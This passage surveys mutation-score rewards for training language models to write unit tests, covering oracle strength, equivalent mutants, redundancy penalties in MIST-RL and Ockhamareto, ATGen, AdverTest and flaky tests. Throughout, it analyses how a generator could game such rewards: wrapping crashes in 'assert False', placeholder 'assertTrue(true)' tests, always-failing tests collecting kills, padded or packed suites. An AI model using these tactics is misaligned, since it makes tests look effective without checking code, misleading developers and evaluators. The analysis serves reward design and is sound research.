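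Oracle Strength = faults that an assertion detects / faults that the tests reach

A fault scores 1 if an assertion fails and 0 if the mutant survives or causes an unexpected exception. However, a fault that changes the type of an exception counts as detected if the test handled the original type and the new exception escapes from the test. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) likewise counts a kill only when an assertion fails, and runs each mutant 30 times because results vary between runs.

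Separating assertion failures from crashes takes some care. In Java, failed JUnit assertions raise `AssertionError` or one of its subtypes, so Shi and colleagues can sort failures by type. In Python, when the expected exception isn't raised, `pytest.raises` fails with an error that isn't an `AssertionError`. A scorer that counted only `AssertionError` as an assertion failure would treat the strong suite's kills of M1 and M6 as crashes.

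A model can also game this distinction by writing a test that catches every exception and then runs `assert False`, which turns a crash into an assertion failure. Shi and colleagues used their score only to measure existing models, so no model was being trained to raise it.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Each model used four methods for every function: a plain prompt, a prompt asking for a plan first, a plan followed by one round of feedback on surviving mutants, and Panta, a tool that repairs tests automatically. Of the 14,320 resulting test files, 72% could be scored. GPT-5.4 had the lowest failure rate, at 13%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B had the highest, at 65%. These failures include 1,073 placeholder files from Panta, whose only assertion is `assertTrue(true)`. Shi and colleagues discarded these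 files, but a pass-on-reference filter would keep them if they compiled.

The tests reached 13,256 of the planted faults, and assertions detected 10,859, or 82%. The rate depended on what the function returned:

| Changed result | Oracle Strength |
|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.90 |
| Enum or class | 0.87 |
| String | 0.86 |
| Object | 0.80 |
| Number | 0.78 |
| Collection | 0.71 |
| Exception type | 0.63 |

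So these models usually write assertions that detect a changed result when it is a simple value, but objects are harder. When Shi and colleagues replaced an object with null, the tests detected the change in 83% of cases. When they kept the object but gave its fields default values, the tests detected only 53 of 163 changes (33%). This is the `is not None` problem applied to objects, and it occurred in models that had no special training on test scores.

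Two gaps make the score look better than it would under a full check. It leaves out results the tests never reach, so a suite can avoid a difficult exception and keep a high score. Its rules also change a floating-point result only when the code returns a literal number, so a Java version of `fee` that returned the variable `cost` as a floating-point number would get no score for its price.

Shi and colleagues don't compare Oracle Strength directly with coverage or with PIT's mutation score, so it is unclear how far the measures diverge. They compare PIT's score with a second score of their own, for control flow. To compute it, they force each condition to be true and then false, and empty or remove other constructs. A condition gets full credit only if the tests detect both changes, and kills caused by crashes don't count.

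| Construct | PIT plants a mutant | PIT's kill rate | Control-flow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 93% | 93% | 45% |
| `else if` | 95% | 95% | 52% |
| `?:` expression | 93% | 93% | 52% |
| `switch` case | 59% | 59% | 44% |
| `switch` default | 45% | 45% | 31% |
| `catch` block | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| `throw` statement | 1% | not given | 48% |

Crash kills are only one possible reason that PIT's figures are much higher. An `if` gets half credit when the tests detect only one of its two changes, and code that the tests never reach gets zero. Shi and colleagues also suggest that PIT's kill rate covers an easier subset of the constructs. The first two columns are almost identical in every row, so PIT's "kill rate" may instead be a share of all constructs. In that case, the tests killed at least one mutant nearly everywhere that PIT inserted one.

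### Faults that the tool never plants

The `throw` row shows a more basic limit of mutation rewards. PIT mutated only about 1% of these statements, so a generator trained on PIT's kills would get almost no direct reward for checking that a function raises an error. It could still get some indirectly. In the `fee` example, the test for a weight of zero kills both M1 and M6, so it would still be rewarded for killing M1 if M6 were missing from the pool.

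Other gaps have no such overlap. The strong suite misses the version of `fee` that gives everybody the member discount. `assert fee(5, False) == 5` would catch it, but the test kills no additional mutants, so a model trained on them gets no extra reward for adding it. A mutant that forces `if member` to be true would introduce this fault, and the test would be rewarded for killing it.

In a fixed pool, the same kinds of edit appear for thousands of functions, so a model could learn them without memorising particular mutants. It would learn to test the boundary of every `<` because the tool keeps changing `<` to `<=`. Testing boundaries is a good habit, but the model would have no incentive to look for forgotten cases or misunderstood requirements. This form of gaming is a prediction that the experiments in this section don't test directly.

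The experiment by Shi and colleagues gives a hint from prompted models. When GPT-5.4 received feedback on surviving PIT mutants, it tested negative numbers in 62% of the cases where they applied, up from 43%. Its score for `catch` blocks, where PIT creates fewer mutants, rose only from 11% to 13%. But its score for `throw` statements rose from 49% to 56% even though PIT hardly ever changes them, so the feedback helped with more than killing mutants.

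### Weighting mutants by difficulty

A simple response to easy mutants is to pay less for them. With GRPO, a designer could set the weight of mutant m to

weight = 1 − (suites in the group that kill m) / (suites in the group)

Suppose a group contains two weak suites, one suite that only checks the price of 4.5, and one strong suite. All four kill M5, so its weight is zero. Two kill M3 and M4, which get a weight of 0.5 each. Only the strong suite kills M1 and M6, which get 0.75 each. Leaving out M2, the scores are:

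| Suite | Ordinary mutation score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0 |
| Price test only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Strong | 1 | 1 |

The weights remove the reward for the easy crash kill without having to classify failures, but they also make scoring mistakes more damaging. Without the pass gate, a test that always fails could be the only one to "kill" M2, and it would earn the highest possible weight.

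The pre-filter of Zhu and colleagues can have the opposite effect, leaving mainly mutants that a simple smoke test kills. No weighting scheme helps with faults that are missing from the pool.

### ATGen's harder programs

*ATGEN* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed pool with faulty programs that change during training. Its test generator, ATGen, reads a programming problem and a faulty solution, then writes one input with an exact expected output. GRPO trains the generator with a reward that gives equal weight to predicting the correct output, exposing the fault and using the right format. The reward for exposing the fault has a pass gate, so a test with a wrong expected output earns nothing for making the faulty program fail. A crash counts as exposing the fault, but this is less of a concern here because every test must also contain the correct exact output.

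To find a harder program, GPT-4o-mini writes several new solutions to the same problem. The system looks for one that passes the generated test but fails at least one human-written test, and replaces the old program with it. In the *adaptive* version, the search starts only if the generator has caught the old fault. Li and colleagues chose not to ask GPT-4o-mini for deliberately subtle bugs, because the generator might then learn to detect artificial faults instead of realistic ones.

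They trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 911 faulty programs, divided into thirds by how hard the faults were for the untrained model to expose.

| Training | Correct output | Correct and exposes the fault | Easy third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 14% | 20% | 8% |
| UTGen (fine-tuning) | 32% | 16% | 23% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed faults | 72% | 34% | 48% | 18% |
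| Reinforcement learning, adaptive faults | 74% | 37% | 51% | 21% |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with a fixed set of faults. The changing programs added three percentage points, or 27 more successful tests out of 911, and part of that could be chance. The gain was slightly larger on the easy third (3.3 points) than on the hard third (2.6 points). If the model had mainly learned to find subtle faults from the harder programs, the hard third should have gained the most.

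The effect was modest partly because harder programs were difficult to find. The search succeeded in 17% of cases with up to 10 attempts and in 24% with up to 30. With more attempts, the share of inputs that could expose the fault rose from 48% to 50%, but the share of correct expected outputs fell from 74% to 71%. The small models in the UTGen experiments showed the same trade-off.

Li and colleagues also tried different rewards on the fixed faults, which gives some evidence about the pass gate:

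| Reward | Correct output | Input could expose the fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output and exposing input, rewarded separately | 45% | 63% | 30% |
| Only tests that succeed at both | 68% | 48% | 30% |

Without the gate, the model chose more revealing but riskier inputs than it did with the gate, and got more of their outputs wrong. The share of useful tests was the same either way, so in this experiment the gate changed which mistakes the model made but not how often it succeeded. The ungated reward still gave credit for correct outputs and used the true output to judge each input, so always-failing tests would not have scored well under it.

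### AdverTest's mutant-writing agent

In AdverTest, Chang and colleagues set two language models against each other without training either. One model writes tests for a program, and the other writes mutants that each change a single line. The first model then receives a description of each surviving mutant and writes tests to kill it. The second varies the surviving mutants and adds new ones on lines that the tests don't run. The mutation score falls when new mutants arrive and rises when new tests kill them, so it isn't a fixed measure of progress. Chang and colleagues instead count the real bugs that the final tests detect.

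On 200 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java projects, AdverTest detected 67% when it used DeepSeek-V3.2. HITS, another method based on language models, detected 61%, and the search-based tool EvoSuite detected 44%. With GPT-OSS-120B, AdverTest detected 57% and HITS 34%. AdverTest's advantage over HITS is statistically significant when results from the two models are pooled, but this doesn't show that the smaller gap with DeepSeek is significant by itself.

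To see which parts mattered, Chang and colleagues removed or replaced them on 50 of the bugs, using GPT-OSS-120B:

| Version | Bugs detected |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54% |
| Mutants from MAJOR, a tool with fixed operators | 46% |
| Surviving mutants mentioned but not described | 40% |
| Feedback on coverage only | 34% |
| No feedback loop | 26% |

Feedback on mutants was clearly more useful than feedback on coverage. Replacing the mutant-writing model with fixed operators lowered the result by eight percentage points, or only four bugs. This difference suggests that more varied mutants help, but most of the benefit seems to come from having any mutants to respond to.

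A smaller experiment shows that a language model also leaves gaps in its pool of mutants. On 12 recent Python bugs, AdverTest at first detected seven. Many of the relevant lines had no mutant because the model had concentrated its edits elsewhere. Chang and colleagues added a step that creates mutants for every line that the tests run but no existing mutant changes, and the system then detected 11. They noticed the problem while adapting the system to Python, so a new set of bugs would be a fairer test.

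In one of those successes, the mutant changed `except TypeError` to `except BaseException`, and the test that killed it exposed the real bug. But the `except` clause was part of the fix and didn't exist in the buggy version. As in most such experiments, the models saw the corrected program, so some mutants could show them where the repair was. A developer looking for an unknown bug would not have that hint.

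### Equivalent mutants in the reward

Equivalent mutants put a ceiling on the mutation score. If E of a function's N mutants are equivalent, the highest score a valid suite can reach is

(N − E) / N

For `fee`, the ceiling is 5/6. The ceiling doesn't change which suite in a GRPO group has the most kills, because no suite can kill the equivalent mutants. But it does make kills count for less relative to other parts of the reward. With a weight of 0.2 for passing and 0.8 for the mutation score, a perfect suite scores 0.8 more than one that passes and kills nothing, provided no mutants are equivalent. If half of the mutants are equivalent, the difference shrinks to 0.4, while the reward for passing stays at 0.2.

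Equivalent mutants do more harm in a system that searches for survivors. In AdverTest, about 3.5% of the mutants were equivalent and 36% survived, so roughly one survivor in ten was impossible to kill. As the tests improve, they kill the ordinary mutants and the equivalent ones remain. More of the system's requests are then for tests that can't exist, and it prompts the second model for variations on those same mutants. ATGen avoids this because each new program must fail a human-written test, which proves its behaviour is wrong.

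Designers can also remove equivalent mutants in advance, and Meta uses a language model to identify them. Kochar and colleagues run a million random tests on each mutant and treat it as equivalent if its outputs never differ from the original's. Random testing can discard the faults that only a carefully chosen input would reveal. M1 differs from the correct `fee` only at a weight of exactly 0, so random fractional weights would almost never expose it. In hardware, a fault that appears for only one value of a 32-bit input has about a 0.02% chance of showing up in a million random tests.

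A designer can also add a known equivalent mutant, such as an unchanged copy of the program, to the pool as a check. No valid test can kill it, so a test that appears to do so must either fail on the reference implementation, which means the pass gate is broken, or be flaky.

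## Redundant tests and rewards for marginal kills

A suite's mutation score depends on which mutants its tests kill, not on how many tests that took. Suppose a generator writes three tests for `fee`, in this order:

| Test | Mutants it kills | Mutants no earlier test killed |
|---|---|---|
| `assert fee(12, True) == 4.5` | M3, M4, M5 | M3, M4, M5 |
| `assert fee(14, True) == 6.5` | M3, M4, M5 | none |
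| `fee(0, False)` must raise ValueError | M1, M6 | M1, M6 |

The last column lists each test's *marginal kills*, the mutants it kills that earlier tests in the suite do not. The test at weight 14 has none. The suite scores 5 out of 6 with or without it, and ten more tests like it would not change the score, but a developer would have to read, run and maintain them all.

### Why extra tests cost nothing

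Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TestDecision*, explain this formally. Let Check(t) be the set of lines that test t runs. A suite S gets a point for everything that at least one of its tests checks:

F(S) = size of the union of Check(t) over all tests t in S

A new test can only enlarge the union, so F never falls. The gain from a test also shrinks as the suite grows. If suite A is part of a larger suite B, anything that a new test x adds to B would also be new to A, so

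F(B with x) − F(B) ≤ F(A with x) − F(A)

A function with this second property is called *submodular*. The same argument works for mutants if Check(t) is the set of mutants that t kills.

When a model is rewarded only for kills, an extra test might add a kill and can't lower the score. Adding a reward for the share of tests that pass can make redundant tests raise the score. The basic reward that Huang and colleagues use gives passing a weight of 0.2. If a suite has one right test and one wrong one, adding two copies of the right test raises the passing share from 1/2 to 3/4 and the reward by 0.05.

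Submodularity also guarantees that a greedy procedure, which always adds the test with the largest gain, will reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with that number of tests. But this holds only if the procedure finds the best test at each step, and a language model may not.

Wang and colleagues train models to follow this greedy rule using coverage. The model writes one test at a time and sees the program with the unexecuted lines marked. Its reward is

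newly covered lines / lines not covered before, if the test runs and passes; otherwise 0

On `fee`, the test at weight 12 earns 7/8, the redundant test at weight 14 now earns 0, and the ValueError test earns 1 because it runs the only line not yet covered. But like other coverage rewards, this one gives the weak suite's two tests the same reward as the strong suite's. Wang and colleagues considered using mutants, but computing a mutation score took 77 seconds on average, which was too slow for their training.

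The evaluation used held-out functions from UnLeakedTestBench (ULT), a set of real Python functions chosen so that models are unlikely to have seen tests for them. With five tests per function, training raised the mutation score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 34% to 57%. The share of tests that ran without errors rose from 17% to 67%, which probably explains much of the gain in mutation score. The fourth and fifth tests together also added more coverage, 2.6 percentage points after training compared with 0.3 before. Every suite had five tests, so the model never had to learn when to stop adding them.

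### MIST-RL's reward and penalty

Zhu and colleagues began with a pilot study of how quickly extra tests stop helping. They had CodeRM-8B, an existing test generator, write 20 tests for each problem in HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval. The first quarter of the tests accounted for over 85% of the full suite's mutation score.

This doesn't by itself show that the model was repeating itself, because each added test tends to gain less as any suite grows. Twenty equally good tests, each with an independent 32% chance of killing any given mutant, would produce about the same result. The more direct evidence of repetition is that about 60% of the later assertions tested branches where earlier tests had already killed all the mutants.

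MIST-RL goes through a suite in order and remembers which mutants are dead. Each test gets one of three rewards:

- If it fails on the reference implementation, it gets a fixed penalty, and the rest of the suite earns nothing.
- If it passes but kills nothing new, it gets −ρ_t, where t is its position in the suite.
- If it passes and kills something new, it gets a reward for the new kills, plus a small bonus for the quality of its assertions.

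The redundancy penalty grows with position:

ρ_t = 0.5 · e^(t/10)

The penalty for a redundant test is 0.61 points if it is the second test and 1.36 if it is the tenth. With one point for each new kill and no quality bonus, the three `fee` tests earn 3, −0.61 and 2, for a total of 4.39. Without the redundant second test, at weight 14, the total would be 5.

Zhu and colleagues also divide the total by the square root of the number of tests, to reduce any bias from length. This acts as a second size penalty, and it can lower the reward for adding a useful test. The test at weight 12 earns 3 on its own. If a second test killed one new mutant, the reward would be 4/√2 = 2.83, so the model would earn more by leaving the second test out.

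It is unclear whether training used this division, because the algorithm in the paper's appendix leaves it out. The coefficients are also inconsistent, and the penalty for a failing test is 1 point in one table but 10 in the algorithm. With the 1-point penalty, a redundant test in seventh place would be penalized slightly more than a failing one.

The quality bonus depends on the form of the assertions, with strict equality checks and checks for exceptions scoring higher than generic true-or-false assertions. Zhu and colleagues expected that a model might write many assertions to collect this bonus, so they capped it, gave it a weight of just 0.05, and awarded it only to tests that add a new kill. These precautions seem sensible, but Zhu and colleagues don't report seeing a model game the bonus.

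A rule that judges tests by their form can also undervalue a good test. In the MIST-RL paper's main example, a mutant makes a loop start at 2 instead of 1. MIST-RL catches it with `assertTrue(move_one_ball([2, 1]))`, because the skipped step is the only one that matters for that list. CodeRM-8B's tests use longer lists and miss the fault. Although `assertTrue` is a generic assertion, it is fully strict here because the function returns only true or false.

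### MIST-RL's results

Zhu and colleagues compared MIST-RL with CodeRM-8B and with Qwen3-14B, a larger general-purpose model. Each cell gives the share of mutants killed and the average number of tests per suite:

| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5%, 7.61 tests | 61.1%, 6.55 tests | 49.1%, 7.37 tests |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7%, 5.12 tests | 66.5%, 4.35 tests | 53.2%, 4.95 tests |
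| MIST-RL | 74.0%, 6.14 tests | 70.3%, 5.17 tests | 57.9%, 5.78 tests |

According to the appendix, MIST-RL started from CodeRM-8B, so the first and last rows compare the same model before and after training. Its test suites became about 20% shorter on every benchmark and killed more mutants. The paper's headline gain of 28.5 points is from HumanEval+, and the gains on the other two benchmarks were about 9 points. The tests were also slightly better at picking out correct programs among candidates.

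The comparison with Qwen3-14B is less clear-cut. MIST-RL killed more mutants, but it used 17% to 20% more tests to do so.

Zhu and colleagues ran two ablations on HumanEval+ that help separate the effects of the reward's parts. When the reward ignored which mutants earlier tests had killed, the mutation score fell from 74% to 65%. When they removed the redundancy penalty, the score stayed high, but the average suite grew from 6.1 to 14.2 tests.

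The second ablation is the best evidence here that a kill reward can cause padding. The suites were almost twice as long as CodeRM-8B's before training. The reward still counted only new kills, so redundant tests earned nothing, but stopping the model from writing them required a penalty.

MIST-RL still doesn't penalize the tokens of redundant tests more than the suite's other tokens, because it adds the tests' rewards together and, like plain GRPO, gives every token in the suite the same advantage.

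### Ockhamareto's size bonus

Huang and colleagues' method, Ockhamareto, adds two things to the basic reward for passing and kills. The first is a bonus for suites on the *Pareto front*, which are those that no other suite in the GRPO group beats. One suite beats another if it has at least as high a basic reward and no more tests, and is strictly better on at least one of the two.

Every suite on the front gets 0.15, plus up to another 0.15 for having fewer tests than others on the front. If the smallest suite on the front gets all of the second part and the largest gets none, a group of `fee` suites could score like this:

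| Suite | Tests | Basic reward | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 12 and ValueError | 2 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.02 |
| Weight 12, weight 14 and ValueError | 3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Weight 12 only | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| `is not None` only | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |

The redundant test now lowers its suite's reward by 0.15. Unlike MIST-RL's penalty, this reduction depends on what else the model wrote for the same function. If every suite needs eight tests to do well, a suite with eight tests can still get the bonus.

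The weak suite misses the bonus only because another suite with one test beats it. If all the other suites had at least two tests, the weak one would be on the front and get the full 0.30, almost doubling its reward. Huang and colleagues say that a suite which trades quality for size earns nothing, but their definition allows such a suite to earn the bonus, because a larger suite can never beat a smaller one.

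The Pareto front is meant to avoid fixing how many more mutants an extra test must kill, but the extra bonus for small suites partly reintroduces such a requirement. If all tests pass, the largest suite on the front needs a mutation score about 19 points higher than the smallest suite's to make up for the 0.15 difference in bonus.

### Credit for each test

Ockhamareto's second addition gives each test its own credit. A passing test's credit is the share of mutants that it is the first to kill, while a failing test gets a penalty. The method subtracts the suite's average credit from each test's credit, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds it to the advantage of every token in that test.

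In Huang and colleagues' example, three passing tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants:

| First kills | Credit | Minus the average of 0.14 | Added to each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.40 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Training can now favour the first test over the other two in the same suite. The adjustments would be +0.11 for the `fee` test at weight 12, −0.14 for the one at weight 14 and +0.03 for the one at weight 0.

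The method has to match each test in the text to the tokens the model produced, and this worked for only 68% of the suites in training. The other suites got the ordinary suite-level advantage.

### Results on ULT

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in three ways. Plain GRPO used only the basic reward. For the comparison with MIST-RL, they reimplemented that method on the same model and data. Their evaluation uses at most the first five tests of each suite:

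| Method | Mutation score | Tests counted | Tests that pass on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.5% | 2.53 | 27.6% |
| Plain GRPO | 18.9% | 3.43 | 42.0% |
| MIST-RL | 31.3% | 4.67 | 72.7% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |

The five-test limit hides much of the difference in test suite size. The untrained model and both baselines wrote 12 to 16 tests per task on average, while Ockhamareto wrote about three. Ockhamareto's first test alone killed 33% of the mutants, slightly more than MIST-RL's first five tests combined. Ockhamareto also had the highest mutation score on four other benchmarks.

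The table is harder to interpret because invalid suites score zero and also seem to count as having no tests. This would explain how a model that writes at least 12 tests can average 2.53 out of a possible five. Ockhamareto's figures fit this explanation. It wrote 3.02 tests per task and 85% of its suites were valid. Multiplying the two gives 2.57, close to the 2.60 in the table.

If the valid suites from the other models nearly always have five tests or more, dividing their counts by five gives the share of suites that were valid. Dividing the other columns by that share gives rough averages for valid suites only:

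| Method | Valid suites | Mutation score when valid | Tests that pass when valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51% | 29% | 55% |
| Plain GRPO | 69% | 28% | 61% |
| MIST-RL | 93% | 34% | 78% |
| Ockhamareto | 85% | 59% | 81% |

On these estimates, plain GRPO taught the model to write suites that run, but didn't make those suites better at killing mutants. The increase in valid suites could explain the whole rise from 2.53 to 3.43 tests, which Huang and colleagues interpret as bloat. On the four other benchmarks, plain GRPO left the number of tests the same or slightly lower. Ockhamareto's advantage remains after the correction, since its valid suites killed far more mutants with fewer tests.

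The comparison with MIST-RL needs some caution because Huang and colleagues, who were testing a competing method, reimplemented it themselves, though they used the better of the two versions they tried. They describe MIST-RL as producing one test per output, whereas Zhu and colleagues' prompt asks for a whole class of tests, and their algorithm scores all of them. Zhu and colleagues' own suites averaged about six tests, so the redundancy penalty may have worked differently in the reimplementation.

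### Which parts of Ockhamareto mattered

The ablations avoid this problem because they change only Ockhamareto's own settings:

| Version | Mutation score | Tests counted | Tests that pass on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.9% | 2.60 | 68.8% |
| No credit for each test | 41.2% | 3.07 | 77.1% |
| No size bonus | 40.0% | 3.21 | 67.2% |
| Heavier credit for each test (0.75) | 43.1% | 2.18 | 62.5% |
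| Heavier size bonus (0.30) | 47.2% | 2.31 | 67.4% |

Removing either part lowered the mutation score by about nine or ten points. The drop from removing the size bonus is surprising, because shortening a suite can't by itself kill more mutants. Huang and colleagues suggest that the bonus favours suites in a better position relative to their group. Another possibility is that shorter suites are more often valid, since the model has fewer chances to make a mistake that stops the whole file from running.

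These figures may also be somewhat inflated. For the settings of the per-test credit, Huang and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest mutation score on five tests, apparently measured on the benchmark itself. They don't report how much results vary between training runs.

Heavier per-test credit lowered the share of valid suites from 85% to 73%. Huang and colleagues say that it destabilised training, and they also describe the suites as smaller. But the same correction as before gives a mutation score of 59% and about three tests per valid suite at both settings, so the valid suites don't seem to have changed much.

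### Credit for coming first

Both MIST-RL and Ockhamareto give all the credit for a mutant to the first test that kills it. If the `fee` test at weight 14 came before the one at weight 12, the weight-14 test would get +0.11 and the weight-12 test −0.14, although neither test had changed.

Huang and colleagues say this bias is intentional. They want the strongest tests first because developers are likely to run those most often. The method worked in that respect, since the first three tests accounted for 99% of the score from five.

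But a test for a rare fault will often have few first kills. In the worked example, the second test kills two mutants that the first missed, but gets almost the same negative adjustment as the test that kills nothing. Those two mutants could easily be the hardest to kill. The suite as a whole is still rewarded for killing them, but the per-test credit penalizes the test that killed them.

A designer could instead split the credit for a mutant equally among all the tests that kill it. The order of the tests would no longer matter, but the two redundant price tests would each get credit for one and a half kills, so the reward would do less to discourage writing both.

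### Packing and the three-test habit

Ockhamareto counts test functions, and a function can contain any number of assertions. A generator could put both price checks and the ValueError check into one function:

```python
def test_fee():
    assert fee(12, True) == 4.5
    assert fee(14, True) == 6.5
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        fee(0, False)
```

This counts as one test with five kills, so it scores higher than every suite in the earlier group, even though it still contains the redundant check. Packing assertions into one test is risky, because one wrong value makes the whole function fail and lose all its kills. Huang and colleagues don't report the number of assertions per test, so we can't tell whether their model learned to do this.

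The evidence is clearer that the model learned a fixed suite size. Its median suite had three tests, its 90th percentile was also three, and its largest suite had six. The number of tests a function needs varies much more. For 100 random ULT functions, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 suites from each of the four models and looked for the *knee*, the point after which further tests add little. The median knee was at three tests, but it ranged from 1 to 14.

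Three tests are about right for a typical function but too few for some. A simple rule based on a function's length or complexity wouldn't fix this, because neither predicted the point at which more tests added little.

### Tests that are redundant only for now

A test with no marginal kills may still be useful. Suppose the mutation tool also changed `2 * (weight - 10)` to `2 + (weight - 10)`. At weight 12 both expressions equal 4, so the first `fee` test misses the fault. At weight 14 they equal 8 and 6, so the "redundant" test catches it. The reward favored dropping that test only because the pool lacked this mutant.

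Changes to the program can have the same effect. *On the Interaction between Test-Suite Reduction and Regression-Test Selection Strategies* (2022) gives an example in which a developer fixes one bug and adds a test for the new version. An older test is then unnecessary for branch coverage, so the developer may remove it, even though it would have revealed another bug.

Developers still don't need to keep every duplicate test, since long suites take time to run and read, and most copies will never find anything. But a size reward should use a varied pool of mutants, because the model will leave out any check that isn't needed to kill the mutants in that pool.

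### Tests that fail on the reference

About 31% of Ockhamareto's tests failed on the reference implementation. If invalid suites count as a zero pass rate here too, the failure rate for tests in valid suites is about 19%. Both rates are high for a model trained partly to write passing tests.

One possible cause is that the reward counts a test's kills without requiring the test to pass, so a test that always fails would earn full marks for kills. Huang and colleagues count kills only from passing tests when they credit individual tests, but their formula for the suite's mutation score doesn't include this condition.

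The results suggest that a gate was in place. Nearly half of the tests in the untrained model's valid suites seem to fail, so most of those suites should contain at least one failing test. Without a gate, their average mutation score would be far above 29%. Huang and colleagues used the same scoring program in training, so failing tests probably earned no kills during training either.

A more likely cause is that the reward penalizes wrong tests only lightly. In a suite of three, one failing test lowers the passing part of the reward by 0.2/3, or about 0.07, which is as much as the model would gain from about eight points of mutation score. Leaving aside the size bonus and the per-test penalty, a model that already has two good tests therefore raises its expected reward by adding a third with a 50% chance of being right, provided that the test would kill more than another 8% of the mutants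 when right.

The trained models behave roughly as this calculation would predict. As the weight on per-test credit rose from 0 to 0.25 and then to the default of 0.5, the share of passing tests fell from 77% to 75% and then 69%. Larger versions of Ockhamareto also killed more mutants but had fewer passing tests:

| Model size | Mutation score | Tests that pass, untrained | Tests that pass, trained |
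|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 49.9% | 27.6% | 68.8% |
| 9 billion parameters | 54.3% | 38.3% | 64.2% |
| 27 billion parameters | 61.0% | 54.6% | 60.1% |

Invalid suites could explain some of the decline, as they did with the heavier per-test credit. Even so, the untrained models show the opposite trend, writing more passing tests as they get larger.

How much the failing tests matter depends on how a developer uses the suite. A developer with a trusted reference can run the tests once and delete those that fail. If the program might contain bugs, someone has to find out whether each failure means that the program is wrong or that the model guessed the wrong value.

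## Flaky tests and false rewards

When a test passes on the reference implementation and fails on a mutant, the scorer assumes that the mutation caused the failure. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, points out that this assumption breaks down for *flaky tests*, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code. Here is one for the `fee` function:

```python
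def test_light_parcel():
    weight = random.uniform(0.5, 10.5)
    assert fee(weight, False) == 5
```

The test picks a random weight and checks for the basic fee. In 5% of runs the weight is above 10, the function correctly adds a surcharge, and the test fails. If the test draws a light parcel when run on the reference and a heavy one when run on a mutant, the scorer records a *false kill*, because the weight caused the failure rather than the mutation.

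### Where flakiness comes from

Randomness is only one source. Gruber, Scharnböck and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?*, list more than a dozen, including these:

- Time: the test requires an operation to finish within a few milliseconds, or depends on today's date.
- Unordered results: the test expects items in a certain order, but the program doesn't guarantee one. Python, for example, can order the strings in a set differently each time it starts.
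- Shared state: the test uses a file or variable that other tests change, so its result depends on which tests ran first.
- Concurrency: the test starts several threads without controlling which finishes first.
- Network access: the test calls a server that is sometimes slow or down.

A test can also disturb its own later runs:

```python
def test_receipt():
    os.mkdir("receipts")
    assert fee(5, False) == 5
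```

The first run creates a folder and passes. Any later run in the same place crashes because the folder already exists.

### How often generated tests are flaky

Gruber and colleagues ran two older tools, EvoSuite for Java and Pynguin for Python, on 6,356 projects and executed every test 200 times, with half of the runs in shuffled order. With EvoSuite's protections against flakiness switched off, 1.45% of its tests were flaky, compared with 0.94% of the developers' tests. For Python, 0.73% of Pynguin's tests and 0.63% of the developers' tests were flaky.

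For language models, the most direct evidence comes from database systems. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, existing test files and asked them to add tests for more corner cases. The files came from SAP HANA, a large closed-source commercial system, and from the open-source systems MySQL, SQLite and DuckDB. The models added about 392,000 tests, of which about 342,000 passed. Berndt and colleagues ran each test 30 times and found 115 flaky ones.

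| System | Generated tests that passed | Flaky | Flaky share | Flaky share of existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 3,451 | 11 | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| MySQL | 1,110 | 5 | 0.45% | 0.61% |
| SQLite | 179,050 | 10 | 0.006% | 0% |
| DuckDB | 158,385 | 89 | 0.06% | 0% |

The totals for SQLite and DuckDB are large partly because one written test counts several times if it runs under several database settings, so the overall flaky share of 0.03% means little.

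Berndt and colleagues conclude that generated tests are slightly flakier than existing ones. The evidence is thin for SAP HANA, where nine of the 11 flaky tests came from a single file, and for MySQL, where the generated tests were less flaky overall. DuckDB is the clearest case, because its developers' tests showed no flakiness.

Unordered results caused 72 of the 115 flaky tests, all of them for DuckDB. The models wrote database queries without an `ORDER BY` clause and then expected the rows in a fixed order. Another 12 tests left behind state that changed their own next run, and nine had concurrency problems. Randomness caused only four. One of these filled a table with 10,000 random numbers and expected a measure of their spread to be exactly 250.

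These counts are probably too low. Thirty runs will almost always expose a test that fails 15% of the time, but they have only a 26% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time. The researchers also ran the tests in separate containers, which hides most problems with shared state.

The models tended to produce the same flaky tests repeatedly. When Berndt and colleagues generated the DuckDB tests two more times, 37 of GPT-4o's 42 flaky tests reappeared the first time and 40 the second. This matters for training because a reward can reinforce recurring behavior much more easily than a chance error.

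### Copying flakiness from the prompt

The nine SAP HANA tests from one file were flaky because the models had called an existing helper function that increases a counter, but never reset the counter. The developers' tests in that file were flaky for the same reason.

Berndt and colleagues measured such copying by adding to every existing C++ test an assertion that fails half the time, then asking the models for more tests. GPT-4o copied the assertion into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. Mistral's figures were 78% and 58%. In most files, a model copied the assertion into either all or none of its new tests.

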